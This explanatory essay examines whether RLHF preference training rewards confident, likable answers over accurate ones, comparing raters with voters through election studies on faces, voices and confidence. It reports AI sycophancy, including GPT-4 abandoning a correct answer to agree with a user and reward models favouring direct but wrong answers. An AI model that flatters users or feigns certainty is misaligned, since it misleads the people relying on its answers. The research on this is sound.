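# Does training AI on human preferences reward charisma over competence? The evidence from elections and from raters

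## What does it mean to say that preference training rewards charisma over competence?

Preference training is the stage of building an AI assistant in which developers adjust a language model to give answers people prefer. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people called raters compare answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the assistant to give answers the second model predicts raters will prefer. Raters often cannot check everything in an answer. Voters are in a similar position with candidates, and research on elections finds that they respond to looks, confidence and likability as well as ability. If raters behave like voters, assistants may be learning to sound good and becoming less accurate as a result.

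Suppose a rater is comparing two replies to the question "Which country produced the most rice in 2020?" The first says, "According to FAO data, India was the largest producer of rice in 2020." The second says that it was probably China, but that this may be wrong. The correct answer is China. The second reply is invented for contrast, but the first is real. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) shows GPT-4 giving it after a user objected to its correct answer, China. A rater who knows about rice will pick the second reply, but one who doesn't, and who has a minute to spend, sees one reply that cites the UN's food agency and one that sounds like a guess.

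*One Bias After Another* (2026) ranks replies in an order most people would agree with. A correct answer stated directly should score at least as high as a correct answer with a hedge, followed by a wrong answer with a hedge and, last, a wrong answer stated directly. All the reward models it tested significantly favoured direct but incorrect answers. Reward models stand in for raters by predicting their choices, so this result is only indirect evidence about raters.

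### From comparisons to a trained model

Much of the later work follows the method in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The developers fine-tuned a pretrained model on example answers written by contractors. A language model samples its text, so the same prompt can yield many different answers, and the contractors ranked four to nine of them at a time. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairs, each recording which answer ranked higher. The contractors agreed with each other on only about 73% of comparisons.

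The developers then fitted a reward model, a network that takes a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns a single number $r(x,y)$. The usual link between these numbers and the raters' choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

$$P(y \text{ beats } y') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))}}$$

When two answers have equal scores, raters are expected to choose each one half the time. If one answer scores 1 point higher, they are expected to choose it about 73% of the time, and if it scores 2 points higher, about 88%. Only the difference between scores matters, because adding the same constant to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

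The formula can also be used backwards, to work out the score gap from raters' choices. In the rice question, if 60 raters in 100 pick India, the wrong answer scores higher by $\ln(60/40)$, or about 0.4. Some of the sixty may have believed the claim, others may have liked the tone, and a few may have skimmed, but the formula uses only how often they chose each answer, not why.

In the last step the developers train the assistant against the reward. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the objective as

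$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}\right)$$

Here $\pi$ is the model's distribution over answers and $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the base policy, the distribution before this training began. The KL term measures how far apart the two are, so the model earns reward but pays for drifting away from where it started. The parameter $\beta$ sets the optimisation pressure: the larger it is, the cheaper the drift. (How a small tilt in $r$ turns into a larger one in $\pi$ is a mathematical question for later.)

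The penalty is there because a reward model is trained on a limited set of answers, and its scores become unreliable for answers very different from those. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes a social chatbot on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, gives an example. The reward model scored the twelfth version's answers above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, but real users' engagement fell. The developers then tried to keep this win rate below 65%.

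In practice, training rewards more than human preference. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists several considerations behind its reward signals, including whether answers are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them. A released model's behavior therefore depends on how these are weighted as well as on the raters, so it is hard to infer the raters' preferences from that behavior.

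### Annotators and users

"Human feedback" comes from two rather different groups, one of which is paid annotators who follow instructions. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, screened them, wrote guidelines for them and answered their questions in a shared chat room. They judged answers to prompts written mostly by other people, so they had to guess what the writer wanted. When helpfulness conflicted with truthfulness or harmlessness, OpenAI told them to put helpfulness first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first when evaluating the finished model.

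Users judge answers to their own questions. They know what they wanted, but often not whether the answer is right. They may press thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or choose between two answers when ChatGPT offers a pair, as *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes. Explicit feedback such as a thumbs-up is rare, and *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) cites a figure of 1–3%. Nobody trains these volunteers or makes them read to the end, and *Users as Annotators* (2025) suggests, without testing it, that their attention may slip on long and detailed answers. Developers can also use what users type next, but *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that training on the content of these replies helped on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

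User feedback may reward manner more than annotators' choices do. *CharacterFlywheel*, a paper on a social chatbot, reports that users tend to press thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common, and often skip it when the bot asks a useful clarifying question. Models trained to predict thumbs-up picked up both patterns, and the developers decided not to use them as a direct training target. But in a small study of the same system, the thumbs-up predictions correlated highly with the reward model trained on annotators' choices, so the difference between the two kinds of feedback shouldn't be overstated.

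### Telling manner from substance in a text

Charisma here means the features of manner that win approval apart from substance: confidence, fluency, polish, warmth and agreement. Competence means being correct and useful on the task. For a politician, it would mean measured ability or performance in office. Both definitions are loose, but researchers can turn them into measurements, for example by counting words. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) counts "strengtheners", which signal certainty, separately from "weakeners", which signal doubt, a useful distinction because a rater might dislike doubt without liking exaggerated certainty.

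Another way is to have different people judge quality, errors and assertiveness. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, gave models a hidden instruction to answer either authoritatively or cautiously. One group of crowdworkers then scored the overall quality of the answers from 1 to 5, a second marked errors, and a third rated how assertive each answer was. The researchers also checked a subset of 300 examples for each type of error themselves, and found that the crowdworkers missed more factual errors in assertive answers. A measure of competence that comes from raters therefore partly reflects charisma.

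Manner and content are hard to separate, however. When Hosking and colleagues asked for caution, refusals rose from 3.5% of answers to 24%, and the remaining cautious answers tended to be shorter, with fewer facts to get wrong, so the change in tone also changed the content. Hedging is also partly content, since "I'm not sure" tells the reader something, and it is a merit when the speaker has good reason to be unsure. Confidence is therefore only a matter of manner when it doesn't match accuracy. Similarly, a rater who rewards an assistant for agreeing with a user who is right is rewarding competence. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examined three collections of human comparisons, checking whether the user's claim was valid. The preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest margins often appeared where agreeing was appropriate.

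### Three claims that need different evidence

"Preference training rewards charisma over competence" can mean that raters reward manner to some degree, that they reward it more than substance, or that training on their judgments makes models less accurate. People easily confuse these three claims, and a toy calculation shows why they shouldn't.

Let an answer's reward be $a$ points for being correct plus $b$ points for sounding sure. Raters reward manner at all if $b$ is above zero, and they reward it more than substance if $b$ is above $a$. Say $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$. On the rice question, the hedged "China" then beats the assured "India" by half a point, and by the Bradley-Terry formula about 62% of raters choose it. But an assistant also gains half a point by dropping the hedge, whether it has the right answer or only a guess. Training would therefore remove hedges everywhere, leaving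 a model that is right exactly as often as before but always sounds certain. This would ruin its calibration, the match between stated confidence and how often it is right. A modest preference for confident answers is enough to do this, even among raters who mostly choose correctly.

Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset on 23 features, such as whether one answer was more truthful or less assertive than the other, and used the labels to predict which answer the rater had picked. No single feature changed the probability that an answer was picked by more than about six percentage points. Truthfulness and agreement with the user's views both raised it. This supports the claim that raters reward more than substance, but it doesn't show that they prefer agreement to truth when an answer can't offer both.

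To test whether raters reward charisma over competence, a study has to set the two against each other. The same researchers showed crowdworkers a convincing defence of a misconception beside a correction that explained the error. They tended to choose the correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

Whether training harms accuracy is a separate question, which only a comparison of models can settle. Sharma and colleagues measured three kinds of sycophancy, which is agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy. When they sampled up to 32 answers per prompt and kept the one that the reward model for Claude 2 scored highest, two of the three kinds decreased. But the selected answers were still more sycophantic than those they got after prompting the same reward model to favor truthful answers. So whether the reward model did harm depends on whether we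 compare the answers it selected with the model's answers before selection or with those selected by a better judge.

### Raters as voters

In the comparison with elections, the rater corresponds to the voter, the answer to the candidate, and the reward to the share of the vote. The comparison is more than a figure of speech because voters and raters both judge a quality they cannot fully observe, and both have cues that are easy to observe. If voters rely on confidence and likability for that reason, raters might too, and we can use the voting research to predict which traits a trained model will pick up.

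Some differences between raters and voters weaken the prediction. Raters usually see two answers to the same question side by side, whereas voters rarely watch candidates attempt the same task. In the rice example, the replies contradict each other, so a careful rater can see that something needs checking. Raters also usually judge text, without a face or a voice, so findings about candidates' looks don't directly apply, and confidence or warmth can matter only as far as the words convey them.

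Other differences push the opposite way. Party loyalty settles many votes before a candidate speaks, and raters have nothing like it, so cues of manner have less to compete with. The most important difference is probably what happens after the vote. An election puts a person in office largely unchanged, whereas training repeatedly shifts the model's behaviour towards whatever scored well. Candidates also adapt to voters, but no campaign can revise a candidate's every sentence against a numerical model of the electorate.

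*Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) points out that an election picks a winner from a fixed list, while RLHF produces a reward model that scores any answer to any prompt, including ones no rater has seen. A reward model that learned to favor confident answers to questions about rice can therefore favor them on questions about medicine too.

No published study appears to have tested the electoral comparison directly, for instance by checking whether the cues that sway people's votes also sway the same people's ratings of AI answers. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* comes closest, and it treats preference training as a matter of rhetoric. For now the comparison can suggest hypotheses, but conclusions have to rest on evidence about raters and models.

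Research that applies social choice theory to RLHF also compares it with voting, but addresses a different question. Social choice theory studies how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, argue that developers should use it to decide whose feedback to collect and how to combine it. In their example, 23 ballots rank options A, B and C, and the winner depends on the counting method. C wins under a points system (the Borda count), A under instant-runoff voting, and B under a method based on head-to-head majorities.

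That is a real problem, but it takes the ballots as given and leaves open why nine of those voters ranked B at the top. If every rater likes an assured tone, no voting rule will remove that preference, and a rule that respects unanimous preferences has to preserve it. Dai and Fleisig allow for this when they suggest that raters might give some features of an answer more weight than their true interests warrant. Charisma, as used here, would be an excess weight on manner. They do not try to estimate such weights, which requires experiments on raters.

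### When is a rater's liking a mistake?

Saying that preference training gives charisma too much weight implies that there is a correct weight, and it isn't obvious that there is one. If people enjoy a warm tone, that may be a good reason for an assistant to have it. One useful approach is to ask what raters are for, and *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes three possible answers. On the extension account, raters apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for. On the evidence account, they supply independent information about facts or about what a community thinks. On the authority account, they are a representative sample of the public, somewhat like a small legislature, and their decision counts because of who made it.

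The accounts differ on what counts as a rater's error. On the extension account, a rater errs by departing from what the designers would have chosen, and the designers may overrule the rater. InstructGPT's developers largely took this approach, and when screening contractors they tended to reject those who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. When ratings are treated as evidence about facts, a rater errs by endorsing a false claim, whatever anybody wanted. When they are treated as evidence about a community's taste, a rater's liking something is itself data, and it misleads only if the rater is unrepresentative. On the authority account, a rater can hardly err as long as the choice is reasonable.

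Coyne recommends choosing the account to fit the question. Factual accuracy, such as whether a medication dose is right, calls for the evidence account. Style, such as whether the tone is excited or neutral, calls for the extension account, under which it is mainly the designers' choice. So a rater who picks the friendlier of two correct replies is wrong only if the designers wanted a drier one. In the rice production example, picking India because the reply sounds sure is a mistake, since tone has no bearing on the answer. The evidence account also explains why adding raters may not help. Pooling judgments improves accuracy when people's errors are largely independent, but raters who share a weakness for confident prose make the same error.

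In practice, most pipelines ask raters only which answer they prefer overall, so the reward model receives a single judgment that mixes facts with tone. This is a problem because liking a factual claim can be an error, while liking a tone often isn't.

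## Do voters favour candidates who look able, sound sure and seem likable?

An election result reflects everything voters know about the candidates, so it can't show on its own how much a face or a tone of voice contributed. Some researchers show people a photograph or a few seconds of video of candidates they have never heard of, then check whether the viewers' judgments match the votes. This method uses real elections, but it can't establish why people voted as they did. Other researchers hire actors or edit recordings to control what differs between candidates. These experiments can show what effect those differences have, though usually only for imaginary candidates.

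### Competent-looking faces

The best-known evidence comes from photographs. *Predicting political elections from rapid and unreflective face judgments* (Ballew and Todorov, 2007) built on experiments that Todorov had published with other colleagues in 2005. In those experiments, participants looked at black-and-white headshots of the winner and the runner-up in races for the US Congress and said which of the two looked more competent. If a participant recognised a face, the researchers discarded their answer for that race. The candidate who looked more competent had won 71.6% of 95 Senate races and 66.8% of 600 House races, where guessing would give 50%. Participants judged the 2004 candidates before the election, and their judgments matched 68.8% of that year's Senate results. In a separate test, 40 people saw each pair of faces for one second, and their judgments matched the results of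 67.6% of the Senate races they saw.

Senate candidates who looked competent tended to do better, but those who looked likable did not. Participants judged the candidates' faces on seven traits, and their answers fell into three groups: competence (with intelligence and leadership), trust (honesty and trustworthiness) and likability (with charisma). Competence scores correlated at 0.58 with the candidates' margins, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The correlations for trust and likability were slightly negative and too small to tell from zero. Voters may well think they are judging substance when they respond to a competent-looking face, since competence is what they say they want. In one set of ratings, 143 participants put it above twelve other traits in someone running for office.

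Faces mattered more when people had no other information. When participants cast pretend votes based on the photographs alone, their votes had a correlation of 0.83 with other participants' judgments of competence, compared with 0.56 for the real votes in the same races. Real voters also knew the parties and had lived through the campaigns, which seems to have weakened the effect of the first impression without removing it.

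Ballew and Todorov repeated the exercise with 89 races for governor. Their 120 participants saw each pair of faces for a tenth of a second, a quarter of a second, or as long as they liked. The participants' judgments matched 64.0% of the results overall, and a longer look did not make them more accurate. The judgments accounted for about 7% of the variation in vote share. New judgments, collected two weeks before the 2006 elections, matched the results of 68.6% of the governors' races and 72.4% of the Senate races.

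The 64% figure in the governors' experiment comes from taking the majority view on each race. The average participant picked the winner only 57% of the time. If 120 people each had an independent 57% chance of being right, their majority would be right more than 90% of the time. Pooling helped much less than that because participants tended to form the same impression of a face, even when it favoured the loser. Pooling averages out individual quirks but keeps shared impressions, and a reward model would probably do the same with its raters' judgments.

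In a further experiment, on 55 races between candidates of the same sex and ethnicity, Ballew and Todorov told some participants to think carefully and make a good judgment. These participants took longer and picked the winner less often than those who answered quickly. The majority of them chose the winner in 60.0% of the races, which is not reliably better than chance, against 70.9% for the quick judgments combined. Because the experiment measured how well judgments matched the vote, it doesn't show that careful participants were better at spotting competence, or that asking raters to think harder would cure them of snap impressions. The careful judgments also remained close to the quick ones, with a correlation of 0.78, so careful thought mostly added noise to the first impression.

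### Ten seconds of silent video

Candidates choose their own photographs, and a well-funded campaign may hire a better photographer. Benjamin and Shapiro (2009), in *Thin-Slice Forecasts of Gubernatorial Elections*, avoided this problem by using clips from televised debates, where both candidates have the same lighting. They showed 264 students, nearly all from Harvard, silent ten-second clips from 58 elections for governor between 1988 and 2002. The students guessed who had won and were paid a small amount if they were right. On average, 58% guessed correctly.

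When the share of students who expected the Democrat to win was ten percentage points higher, the Democrat's vote share was about 2.4 points higher on average. The students' guesses accounted for about 22% of the variation in vote share across the 58 elections. Growth in the state's income, a standard predictor in election forecasts, accounted for less than 6%.

The students' guesses overlap with incumbency and campaign spending as predictors of the vote, so the figure doesn't mean that charisma decides a fifth of an election. Incumbency alone accounted for about 26% of the variation, and spending alone for about 36%. When Benjamin and Shapiro controlled for both and for the state's voting history, the link between guesses and votes shrank by more than half. Adding the guesses to those controls predicted only about two percentage points more of the variation in elections outside the fitted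 data, or nearly seven in elections that more than 30 students had judged. Perhaps appealing candidates raise more money, or perhaps sitting governors have learned over four years in office how to look like a governor.

The students could not tell from the clips which candidate was the Democrat (53% got it right, no better than chance), so they weren't inferring policy positions. Their ratings of how likable, attractive and leader-like each candidate seemed explained about a third of the accuracy of their forecasts, and it is unclear what explained the rest.

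In sessions that compared clips with and without sound, hearing the candidates raised students' accuracy at guessing the party from 52% to 58% but slightly lowered their accuracy at guessing the winner, from 57% to 53%. When the researchers muffled the audio, so that students could hear the tone of voice but not the words, accuracy at guessing the winner stayed at 57%. The words therefore seem to have misled them, although the difference was only marginally significant. Students also felt surer of their forecasts with full sound than without. These results slightly weaken the comparison with raters of text, since the appeal that students detected seems to have been in everything but the words.

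The students were also forecasting how other people would vote. When they said whom they would vote for themselves, their answers predicted the results only weakly, possibly because their own politics influenced their choices. The study is therefore better evidence that people can recognise an appealing candidate than that they would all vote for one.

### When a face matches the vote without moving it

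None of this shows that looks win votes. Suppose that faces have no effect on votes, but that parties know roughly which seats they can win, and impressive people prefer to run where they have a chance. Suppose also that challengers get 48% of the vote in competitive races and 35% in hopeless ones, with equal numbers of each. If 70% of the challengers in competitive races look competent, but only 30% of those in hopeless races do, then the competent-looking challengers will average about 44% of the vote and the others about 39%. A researcher comparing photographs with results would find that competent-looking challengers did five points better, even though their faces had no effect on the vote.

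Something like this does happen. Atkinson, Enos and Hill (2009), in *Candidate Faces and Election Outcomes*, estimated the facial competence of 972 congressional candidates and found that in more competitive races the party out of office tends to run candidates with better faces. They then combined the face scores with survey data on individual voters, controlling for how competitive the race was and which party each voter supported. A better face was still worth about 4 points to a Senate challenger among independent voters, and 1 to 3 points among partisans. In none of the 99 Senate elections they studied was the challenger's face enough to change the winner. (These are the original figures; Atkinson and colleagues published a corrigendum in 2010.)

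An effect of a few points is much smaller than a 70% success rate at picking winners suggests. Both findings can be true, because faces could predict winners without influencing voters much if able-looking candidates tend to run in races they are likely to win. Independents respond to such cues more than partisans do, so raters, who have no party to be loyal to, may respond more like independents.

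Benjamin and Shapiro looked for the same problem in their own data. If appealing candidates were running where their party was already strong, the students' guesses should also have matched the previous election's results, but they barely did. The guesses were also unrelated to income or unemployment in the state. This makes selection a less likely explanation of their findings, though they concede that they could check only the factors they had measured.

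They also considered that candidates who expect to win might look more relaxed, so the students' guesses might have reflected the candidates' own forecasts. To check, they had ten research assistants rate how confident each candidate seemed. The difference in rated confidence between the two candidates was unrelated to the vote and to the students' guesses. This answers the objection, but it also means that looking more confident than one's opponent brought no visible advantage in these 58 real elections. Candidates who look able may also really be able, and voters may be responding to that ability. Testing this requires evidence on how politicians perform in office.

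### Lower voices

A voice is easier to experiment on than a face, because software can change its pitch without changing anything else. Klofstad, Anderson and Nowicki (2015), in *Perceptions of Competence, Strength, and Age Influence Voters to Select Leaders with Lower-Pitched Voices*, recorded five men and five women saying "I urge you to vote for me this November". They made a higher and a lower version of each recording, about as far apart as middle C and the A below it. 803 American adults, aged 18 to 78, heard either the men's pairs or the women's, and said which voice in each pair they would vote for and which sounded stronger, older and more competent.

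The lower version of the men's voices won about 60% of the votes. For the women's voices, the lower version won 67% among male listeners and 76% among female listeners. Each pair came from one person saying one sentence, so pitch must have caused the difference. Listeners also judged the lower voice more competent, by similar margins, although Klofstad and colleagues know of no evidence that people with lower voices have more ability. But *Preference for Leaders with Masculine Voices Holds in the Case of Feminine Leadership Roles* (Anderson and Klofstad, 2012) found that women had no preference between higher and lower male voices for posts that women typically hold.

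Experiments that ask listeners to choose between two recorded voices exaggerate how much voices matter, because listeners have no other basis for choosing. In the 2012 US House elections, candidates with lower-pitched voices did win a larger share of the vote against male opponents, even after controlling for spending and incumbency, but candidates with higher-pitched voices did better against female opponents. In *Sounds Like a Winner*, a Scientific American article for a general audience, the researchers say that a candidate's voice is unlikely to override voters' views on policy and party.

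Pitch has no obvious counterpart in written text, and the effect of vocal confidence may not carry over to text either. *Voice Persuades* (2019) found in experiments that people trying to persuade others tend to speak louder and vary their volume more. Speaking this way persuaded listeners even when they noticed the attempt, because it made speakers seem more confident without making them seem less sincere. But delivery could persuade even where attempts to persuade through wording failed.

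### A confident bearing

The clearest test of whether voters favour confident candidates comes from Canada. In *Candidate Confidence and Electoral Appeal*, Dumitrescu, Gidengil and Stolle (2014) varied both the quality of a candidate's message and how confident he looked. They filmed a middle-aged actor of average looks playing a candidate and giving two speeches, one well structured and well informed, the other poorly structured and poorly informed. He gave each speech twice, once with an upright posture, open arms and firm gestures, and once with a bent back, crossed hands and hardly any gestures. The party, clothes and background stayed the same, and all the participants already favoured the party.

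In *Politicians who do not appear confident as political 'performers' are viewed less favourably by voters* (Dumitrescu, 2014), the confident bearing raised ratings of the candidate's qualifications by about 6 percentage points and of his chances of winning by about 10. The better speech raised each by about 6. Confidence made no difference to a third kind of judgment. These viewers therefore rewarded substance about as much as manner when they rated his qualifications. Confidence had its biggest effect on ratings of his chances of winning, which are guesses about how other people will vote. Dumitrescu points out that these guesses can still matter when a party's members choose a candidate partly for being able to win.

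What the experiment calls speech quality includes assertiveness as well as substance. *Gender and Electoral Communication* (2013), a conference paper by the same three researchers, describes a pair of speeches on environmental policy. The strong version has three clear priorities and lines such as "I say we can and we will!" The weak version makes much the same proposals but in longer sentences, with more passive verbs and phrases like "I would like" and "I believe". Students who read both found the strong one better argued, but it is also more assertive. If a rater preferred the text of the strong version, we could not tell whether the reason was its structure or its assurance.

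The conference paper adds a female actor and analyses 189 students' ratings of the two candidates on a five-point scale. Appearing confident raised competence ratings by about half a point, while the stronger speech made almost no difference. The stronger speech did raise leadership ratings when the candidate delivered it confidently (2.81, against 2.42 for the weaker speech), but not otherwise (1.89 against 2.04). Seeming unconfident hurt the woman's ratings more than the man's. Both papers come from one research team using the same design, so neither independently confirms the other, and their results differ on how much the speech mattered. Dumitrescu and colleagues also cite an analysis of a televised German debate from 2005, which found that viewers relied more on what the candidates said than on how they looked.

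Confidence mattered in this experiment but was unrelated to the vote in 58 real races, likely because the actor looked much less confident than any real politician would. Candidates who reach a televised debate for governor rarely hunch over with their hands crossed, so voters have less difference between them to notice. The experiment may mostly have measured how much looking defeated hurts a candidate. That is still relevant to AI, because a language model can easily produce answers that sound much less sure than any politician.

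### Saying that one isn't sure

Someone can speak with assurance and still admit that the outcome is uncertain, as weather forecasters do. Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, separated an adviser's assurance from the uncertainty of the advice in 11 studies with 4,806 participants, who received advice and then forecast an uncertain event. In most studies participants rated the advice, and in two they chose between advisers.

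An adviser who began with "I am not sure, but" got worse ratings than one who spoke confidently, and in one study, opening with "I am very confident that" improved the ratings. But advisers were not rated worse for giving a range of outcomes, putting a number on the probability or saying that one event was more likely than another. Participants who had to choose between two advisers were more likely to pick the one whose advice was uncertain than the one whose advice was certain. *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*, Chicago Booth's summary of the research, mentions one exception: people disliked it when an adviser who seemed confident added "probably".

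In later experiments, Gaertig and Simmons (2023) put confidence intervals around advisers' numerical estimates. In all but one of these studies, participants followed the advice rather than their own forecast more often when it included an interval, though the difference was not always statistically significant. Advisers who state their uncertainty precisely may look as though they have done the necessary work.

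This gives a more exact prediction than "people like confidence". The hedged reply about rice has both the word "probably" and an admission of doubt, much like the two phrasings that counted against advisers. If raters behave like these participants, they would mark down a reply giving China an 80% chance less, though it would be just as honest about the doubt.

The participants, however, were forecasting events that nobody could be sure about. The question of which country produced the most rice in 2020 has a known answer, so a rater may reasonably wonder why an assistant is giving odds on it. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* (Palmeira and Heath, 2025) found that people who tend to think reflectively see moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones. But the effect of reflective thinking disappeared when the situation was highly certain. Tolerance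 of doubt may therefore depend both on who is judging and on whether the question seems to have a known answer.

Research also suggests that politicians can gain support by admitting what they don't know. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Politicians who communicate with humility are more likely to get votes* describes two experiments on intellectual humility, or awareness of the limits of one's knowledge. In the first, 477 people were asked how humble they would like an imaginary politician to be, and they wanted a good deal of humility, especially from the other party. In the second, 843 people judged imaginary politicians who communicated with more or less humility. Participants who saw a politician as humbler also rated that politician as warmer and more competent, and were more willing to vote for them, regardless of the politician's party.

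The same pattern held for Joe Biden and Donald Trump, but their case is weak evidence, since people may call a politician humble because they already like him. The research is also new. In *Unveiling the perception of politicians' intellectual humility*, Cooper and Olcaysoy Okten (2024) knew of no earlier work on how people perceive intellectual humility in political leaders.

The Harvard summary advises speakers who want to win over an audience to say "I believe" rather than "I know". Yet "I believe" is one of the phrases the Canadian researchers used to make their weak speech sound tentative. Perhaps such phrases make speakers sound open-minded if they otherwise seem in command, but weak if they don't. None of these experiments tested that explanation, but it fits the finding that advisers can admit uncertainty as long as they don't seem unsure of themselves.

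Confidence is also risky, since events may prove the speaker wrong. In two 2013 experiments, confident advisers gained credibility if they were accurate, but got low ratings if they were inaccurate and people knew their record. When people could not see the record, or had to pay to see it, confident advisers kept their influence whether or not they were accurate. Confidence also made people less interested in buying an adviser's record, which would have shown whether that confidence was justified. Raters are in a similar position, since every check takes time and they may never learn whether the chosen answer was right.

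### Likability and warmth

The evidence that voters favour likable candidates is weaker than often assumed. Candidates whose faces looked likable or charismatic did no better in the Senate races. In the debate clips, likability was correlated with the students' forecasts, but likability, attractiveness and leadership together explained only a third of the forecasts' accuracy. The humility experiments link warmth to votes, but people also saw the warmer politicians as more competent, so the experiments don't isolate the effect of warmth.

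Voters differ in whether they prefer competence or warmth. Bennett Callaghan, Michael Kraus and John Dovidio ran three experiments, summarised by the CUNY Graduate Center (2020), in which people judged candidates who came across as either competent or warm. Voters of relatively high socio-economic status tended to prefer the competent candidate, while voters of lower status tended to prefer the warm one. If raters differ in the same way, a company that recruits graduates to judge its model's answers may end up with a less warm assistant than a company that recruits from the general public.

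### What to expect from raters

Looking or sounding competent has the strongest support. Apparent competence predicted results in hundreds of races, including some not yet held, and people responded to it in both faces and voices. It probably does affect votes, but only by a few percentage points after accounting for which candidates run where. The equivalent in text would be an answer that reads as if an expert wrote it, and I expect raters favour such answers to some extent.

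Whether confidence helps depends on how the speaker shows it. In the laboratory, a slumped posture hurts a candidate somewhat, and across a large set of studies, advisers who open by saying they are not sure get lower ratings. Advisers who give a probability or a range are not rated lower, at least when nobody could know the answer. If people rating AI answers react the same way, then they will probably mark down vague hedges more than precise ones and favour overconfident answers most where checking is hardest.

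It is less certain that raters will favour warmth, and its effect may depend on who the raters are. None of these experiments varied whether a candidate told voters what they already believed, so they don't show whether agreement, the remaining part of charisma, affects voters' choices.

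## When do elections reward ability instead?

On average, a competent-looking face adds a few percentage points to a candidate's vote. That average includes both people who follow politics closely and people who know little about the candidates. If voters judge by looks when they lack better information, looks should matter most to those who have seen the candidates but know little else about them.

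### Voters who see a lot and know little

In *Looking the Part*, Lenz and Lawson (2011) tested this idea on the 2006 elections for US senators and governors. They took Ballew and Todorov's ratings of which candidate looked more competent in 64 of these races and matched them with a large survey of voting intentions. The survey included 21 questions that tested political knowledge. About half of the respondents also reported how often they had watched nine kinds of television programme in the previous week.

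Suppose that the share of raters who think a Senate candidate looks more competent than the opponent rises by ten percentage points. Lenz and Lawson estimated how many points this adds to the candidate's share of the vote among different groups:

| Political knowledge | Little or no television | Average viewing | Most viewing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | 0.8 | 2.0 | 4.8 |
| Middle half | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.3 |

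Differences of ten points in the ratings are common, and a gain of 4.8 points is about as large as the incumbency advantage in House elections. Among people who watched little or no television, knowledge made no difference, presumably because they had rarely seen the candidates' faces. Races for governor followed the same pattern. Among the least informed voters, a ten-point advantage in looks gained a candidate about 1.1 points among those who watched less television than the median and 3.2 points among those who watched more.

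The apparent advantage of a good face is largest among heavy television viewers who know little about politics, which makes it more likely that looks really do win votes. If the advantage arose only because hard-working candidates both win more votes and take more trouble over their photographs, it should be at least as large among well-informed voters. The pattern remained when Lenz and Lawson controlled for spending, incumbency, experience, education and how competitive the race was, though some of the estimates pass only a lenient test of statistical significance. But nobody assigned people to watch television, and uninformed heavy viewers may differ from other voters in ways the survey did not measure.

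Ahler and colleagues address that problem in *Face Value?* with two experiments run just before primary and general elections. They randomly assigned voters to ballots with or without photographs of the candidates. The photographs increased the vote for better-looking candidates. In general elections, they swayed poorly informed voters, while well-informed voters appeared immune. In primaries, however, they swayed even well-informed voters and strong partisans.

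A US primary is a contest within one party, so the party label doesn't help voters choose. This suggests that knowing which party they want is largely what protects well-informed voters in a general election. They may be no better than anyone else at comparing the abilities of two candidates from the same party. A primary is the closer parallel to rating AI answers because raters have no party label to rely on either. Even a well-educated rater can know nothing about the subject of an answer, such as rice production.

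A little relevant information may help voters a great deal. In *Voting Can Be Hard, Information Helps*, Crowder-Meyer, Gadarian and Trounstine ran experiments on contests in which voters often know little more than a candidate's name. Participants used race, ethnicity and gender as cues, but learning the candidate's occupation almost eliminated these effects. Race and gender are not charisma, so it is a guess that information would also weaken the effect of confidence or polish. Lenz and Lawson cite a study of elections to urban development boards in which voters had little information and the ballot carried photographs. The best-looking candidates had close to a 90% chance of winning.

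### Does a low voice indicate ability?

Relying on a cue does little harm if the cue is accurate. If people with competent-looking faces were more competent, a voter who knew nothing else would be right to choose by face. Research on whether faces reveal character has had mixed results. As of 2011, Lenz and Lawson knew of no study that had checked whether better-looking candidates do a better job in office.

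Klofstad and Anderson ran this kind of check on voices. *Voice Pitch Sways Voters, Doesn't Result in Better Leaders* (Galoustian, 2018) reports that they compared the voice pitch of members of the US Congress with a ranking of the members' power in 2005 and 2006. Klofstad explains in Science Trends' *Voice Pitch Influences Voters, But Do We Pick Better Leaders* that the ranking combined expert opinion with more objective measures, such as seniority, committee posts and influence on legislation. Voice pitch was unrelated to a member's rank. They also ran an experiment in which people heard political statements, such as "You should support stronger gun control laws", in voices of different pitch. The lower voices were no more persuasive.

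Klofstad concludes that the preference for low voices is neither good nor bad for democracy, because it doesn't affect the quality of the leaders voters choose. The evidence doesn't quite support this, because the ranking measures power in Congress, which is not the same as good judgment, and includes only people who had already won an election. If voters reward both low voices and ability, a candidate with a high voice needs more ability to win. Among the winners, this would offset any weak link between low voices and ability among all candidates.

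A cue that says nothing about ability can also do harm by outweighing one that does. If two candidates differ slightly in ability and the less able one has the deeper voice, some voters will choose that candidate because of the voice. Over many elections, these mistakes would lower the average ability of the winners, even if people with low voices are as able as everyone else.

### Selection by parties in Sweden

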